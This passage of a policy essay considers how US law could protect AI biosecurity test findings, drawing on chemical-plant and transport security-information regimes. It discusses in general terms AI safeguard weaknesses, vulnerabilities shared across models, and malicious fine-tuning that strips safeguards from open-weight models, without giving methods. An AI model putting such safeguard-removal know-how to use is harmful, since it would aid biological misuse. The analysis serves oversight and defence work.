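Congress could adopt CVI's system of authorized users, who completed training and received a unique number. This gave the government a list of approved readers without requiring security clearances. If the application included a basic background check, the system would also answer the complaint that people can handle CUI without being vetted. However, people rarely apply to see information they don't know exists, as GAO found when it asked local emergency planners about chemical plants. The agency in charge could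 therefore enroll state health officials, virologists and developers' safety staff before it had any findings to share. It should store their names separately from the findings, because the intruders who breached the system that chemical plants used for their filings may also have seen its list of authorized users.

The law should also bind the people who receive a finding, including contractors, advisers and other developers. CUI binds outsiders only through agreements, which the agency may not have obtained. CVI went much further and placed duties on anyone who should have known that a leaked document was CVI, including journalists. An AI law could cover most of the likely readers without going that far.

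Rules for the developer's own copy are harder to design. Requiring the developer to store it securely would close the largest gap in CUI, but also requiring secrecy could stop a company from warning the public about its own product. Congress could require developers to protect hazardous transcripts and details of unrepaired weaknesses, but still let developers publish ratings and summaries.

Someone outside the agency that marks a report should be able to overrule the marking. When TSA blacked out parts of the Inspector General's airport audits, he could appeal only to TSA. An independent board of biologists and AI specialists could decide such disputes. It could also check a random sample of markings, since outsiders can't challenge the marking on a document they don't know exists. With a board, more people would see hazardous material and some decisions would take longer. Many of the best-qualified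 members would also have worked for a developer or an agency with an interest in the result.

Every protected finding should carry an expiry date. SSI becomes easier to obtain after three years, but only if someone requests it, and PCII usually stays protected until the company gives up the protection. With automatic expiry, protection would end unless the agency acted to extend it. Some biological details will still be dangerous when the date arrives, so the law would have to allow renewals, and officials might approve them out of habit. Requiring them to reread the document and give a written reason would discourage that, but it would add work.

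Finally, the protection should last as long as the government holds the data. The law behind CVI expired while CISA still had sixteen years of filings from chemical plants. The 2015 cyber information-sharing law avoids this with a clause that continues to protect information shared before the law expires. Congress would give up some leverage, because the threat of expiry can force an agency to improve a bad program. But it could keep most of that leverage by letting only the power to collect new reports expire.

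### How a model differs from a plant

A chemical plant's security plan describes one site. Someone who wants to know which gate has a broken lock must visit the plant, find an insider or steal the plan. The operator can also post a guard at the gate until it repairs the lock. Keeping an AI model's weakness secret works less well because anyone who can use the model may find the weakness by questioning it.

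O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which academic researchers test an AI tool for biological design before its release and find that it can produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses. Forecasts suggest that many more people could build a similar model within six to twelve months. The government uses that time to confirm the finding in a laboratory, help DNA suppliers improve their screening and look into new vaccines. Secrecy is useful in this example only because defenders can act before others catch up.

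The California report notes that models from different developers can share a vulnerability. A likely reason, given in *The Invisible Backbone* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is that a handful of companies build the main models from overlapping training data. The nearest equivalent in the chemical industry would be a faulty valve that one manufacturer had sold to a hundred plants. The first plant to find the fault should tell the others before anyone publishes it. An AI regime should therefore not end protection as soon as the first developer has repaired its model, because an attacker could try the published method on the others.

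Findings can also become outdated. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the one that was said to represent the launch candidate. After an update, such results could overstate or understate the risk. In its report on the earlier GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that the model regularly steered hazardous questions towards safer answers, but had not systematically tested whether a determined user could defeat this. An official who read only the first half of that finding a year later, and applied it to a newer model, could be badly misled. Each protected report should therefore name the version tested and describe what the testers did not examine.

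Only some findings resemble a plant's weak point, and they need different periods of protection:

| Finding | Closest comparison | When secrecy stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard weakness in one company's hosted model | A broken lock at one plant | When the company repairs it |
| A safeguard weakness that many models share | A faulty valve in many plants | When the other developers have had time to repair it |
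| A transcript with usable biological instructions | A hazardous laboratory method | When the same instructions are public, which may never happen |
| A threat scenario | General knowledge about attackers | When public sources describe the same route |
| A headline rating | General knowledge about the technology | Usually at release |

The site-security regimes best suit the first row, the weakness in the model. The transcript is closer to the methods in the bird flu papers, since its instructions would work just as well if a different model had produced them. A single protection period for the whole report would therefore be too long for the weakness and possibly much too short for the biological instructions.

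### Downloadable models

The comparison with a plant is weakest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. A company can repair a model on its own servers for every user at once, but it cannot recall copies from other people's computers. Protection that lasted until the developer repaired the weakness would never end for those copies.

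Downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's tests of its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and downloadable models from two Chinese companies did about as well. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap in hacking ability. It found that two leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in biology may be different, but if it is also less than a year, keeping the best closed model's abilities secret will be of little use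 after a year. The twelve months that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for a vulnerability would also be a sensible limit for most capability ratings.

Thorough testing of an open model also produces more dangerous records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment must consider malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make the model harmful. A thorough report might therefore explain how to remove the safeguards, and the method would work on every existing copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that researchers have studied defenses for open models less than those for closed ones, so testers may have no good fix to recommend.

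The best time to report a danger in an open model is before its release, when the developer can still retrain it or keep it private. At that stage the finding is much like a weak point in a plant's security. After release, there is little reason to withhold the model's risk rating, because capable attackers can test the model themselves, while DNA suppliers and health officials may not know that they need to prepare. The fine-tuning method and the hazardous transcripts should stay restricted. Naming the model seems right if it is already popular. The choice is less clear for an obscure model that refuses almost nothing, because the announcement might attract its first dangerous users.

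Existing law does little to help the government protect AI biological findings. A foreign developer may never submit a report, and FOIA Exemption 4 may not cover a university's tests of a free model. A new law would have to cover findings regardless of who made or tested the model.

### Existing proposals

O'Brien and colleagues seem to be the only ones who name any of the three older regimes as a precedent for protecting AI findings. They propose a government coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond. In one sentence of an appendix, they cite PCII as a strict way to protect such reports. They also mention the Traffic Light Protocol, a looser system that leaves more to the recipient's discretion. Elsewhere they cite the security plans that chemical plants had to file as a precedent for making companies submit plans, without discussing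 CVI. No published proposal appears to recommend CVI or SSI as a model for AI.

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) is also an awkward fit because the proposal calls for Congress to make reporting mandatory, while PCII protects only what companies volunteer. The proposal's preferred model for the legislation is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose protections would have to be extended well beyond threats to computers.

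Hersman (2026), a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, makes a more detailed proposal in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. An "AI Threat Fusion Center" would give companies and intelligence agencies a two-way classified channel. Companies would report suspicious behavior, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do. The government would tell them how real attackers are trying to use AI, and the center would also run classified tests. Hersman suggests starting with biology because most observers agree that AI biological risks are coming. Hersman also notes that government and industry have no established way to share information about these risks.

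The center would keep companies' information from regulators and prosecutors who might use it to punish them. This invites the same criticism as PCII's ban on regulatory use, that the government could learn of a danger and be unable to act on it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* suggests a better arrangement, in which developers would be protected from liability only if they submitted their models for testing and addressed the risks that testers found. Someone would have to judge whether a developer's fixes were adequate, but PCII protection doesn't depend on fixing anything.

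Most other proposals concern who should receive the information:

- Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the federal hub, working with the Commerce Department's testing center.
- CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from a Georgetown University research center, suggests the Frontier Model Forum as a contact point, or a new Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI. ISACs are bodies through which companies in an industry exchange warnings.
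- President Trump's AI Action Plan also called for an AI ISAC, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) asks for a forum that includes biosecurity experts.

These proposals pay much less attention to the legal status of a finding once it arrives. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for clear rules on handling and protection but does not draft them. Hersman discusses export controls and antitrust law in some detail but does not mention FOIA. This omission would not matter for the center's classified files, but any unclassified version it prepared would need a statute to protect it from disclosure.

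ARI instead asks the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The designation would strengthen the argument that a leading model is a vital asset under the PCII law, but not the argument that a hazardous answer concerns the model's own security.

SecureBio states in its principles for model assessment that it withholds hazardous information and protected intellectual property from its published reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not use redactions to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. SecureBio discloses whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

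This rule is modest, but TSA's redactions came with nothing like it. Readers who know that the missing text matters can treat the published conclusion with more caution. The sample wording that McCaslin and colleagues offer developers serves a similar purpose. It lists unreported tests of twelve threat scenarios as important evidence and states that six government biosecurity experts confirmed the overall risk category. Both approaches depend on the honesty of the people who saw the full text. SecureBio also needs developers' permission to test unreleased models, and some developers pay its costs, though it discloses this funding.

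The fusion center and the redaction rule would work well together. The center would send dangerous details to people who can use them, and the rule would require it to tell everyone else how much those details mattered.

### Three objections

#### The worst findings should simply be classified

Some findings don't need a new regime for catastrophic information, because classification already provides criminal penalties, secure buildings and trained staff. If government testers obtained working instructions for a new pathogen, for example, they should classify the transcript.

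Hersman expects company staff to be cleared slowly and the cleared group to remain small and limited to US citizens. To inform others who need to act, the center would therefore also need one-time briefings and "tear line" versions, which leave out the most secret material so that more people can read the rest. An engineer repairing a safeguard would often work from one of those versions. Even a scheme built on classification thus produces sensitive documents at a lower level, which an unclassified regime could protect.

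Classification also makes the overall risk harder to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that classified data and information hazards cause part of the uncertainty about how much AI adds to biological danger. Researchers often have to test models on harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Customers face a similar problem with the government's classified hacking review. They will not know which tests a model took or what counted as a pass, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

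#### Any new label will hide failures

The best evidence for this objection comes from the chemical company Bayer CropScience. On August 28, 2008, a tank exploded at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. Another tank about 80 feet away could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, planned to discuss the 2008 accident at a Bayer chemical plant at a public meeting in March 2009. Bayer told the board that information about the plant was sensitive security information (SSI) under a maritime security law that the Coast Guard administers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident* reports that the board canceled the meeting while it examined the claim. The Coast Guard later said it would clear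 the release of the information, but The Washington Times (2009) reported that Bayer had still stamped about 2,000 pages as SSI.

The transcript of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009) records investigators' finding that a company lawyer had instructed staff to be "liberal" with the SSI label. Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, admitted that the company had acted partly from "a desire to limit negative publicity" and to avoid pressure to reduce its stock of the chemical. He also cited "legitimate security concerns". These were probably real too, which makes such a claim hard to reject quickly.

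Senator Jay Rockefeller responded with a bill to forbid using SSI to conceal violations or prevent embarrassment, according to SEJ's *Rockefeller Introduces Bill To Outlaw Bayer Chem Secrecy Ruse*. Title 49 now contains much the same ban. The ban is a weak remedy where the agency that applies the label also judges whether the label was misused.

The Bayer case suggests two safeguards against misuse of markings. A company's marking should lapse after a short period unless an official confirms it, so that the company can't delay a public meeting for weeks just by marking documents. The officials who review markings must also understand the subject. Representative Greg Walden told the hearing that the board and the Coast Guard at first had to take Bayer's claims at face value, partly because they did not know how the rules applied to chemical plants. Officials with no training in biology would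 be in the same position if a developer insisted that an embarrassing transcript was hazardous.

Even with these safeguards, a label would hide some failures. But the government already withholds a great deal about AI testing without a label. The Commerce Department's center has stopped publishing its research, and the White House released none of the 30 records on its testing framework. A statute with a narrow definition and a review board would give outsiders more grounds to challenge withholding than they have now.

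#### A central store becomes a target

The 2024 intrusion into the chemical plants' filing system shows that this danger is real, and strict rules about who could read the filings did not prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a coordinator would need extremely strong security. They would have it collect only what it needs to pass each report to the right agency, excluding training data, training techniques and model design.

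Their list is still long and includes the full results of dangerous-capability tests, the developer's current and planned safeguards, and the location of the computers used for training. They estimate that the office would need about $8 million a year, including $1.5 million for technology, to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That budget looks small for a collection that foreign intelligence services would strongly want to read.

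A safer design would leave the transcripts with the developer and let officials read them there. The developer will have a copy either way, so a second copy in Washington can only add to the risk of theft, even if, as Rosen and Covino warn, most leading AI companies are vulnerable to skilled state and criminal hackers. An intruder would also have to break into several companies to collect what one agency would otherwise hold.

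The government would then depend on developers to preserve the evidence. California's SB 53 already requires them to keep the unredacted text of their published safety documents for five years, and a federal law could extend that duty to transcripts. The law would also need to provide for companies that close.

This arrangement would not work for tests the government runs itself, because the agency's copy may be the only one. For those tests, the best protection is to keep less information, as far as federal records law allows. CISA could have done this with the chemical plants' oldest filings.
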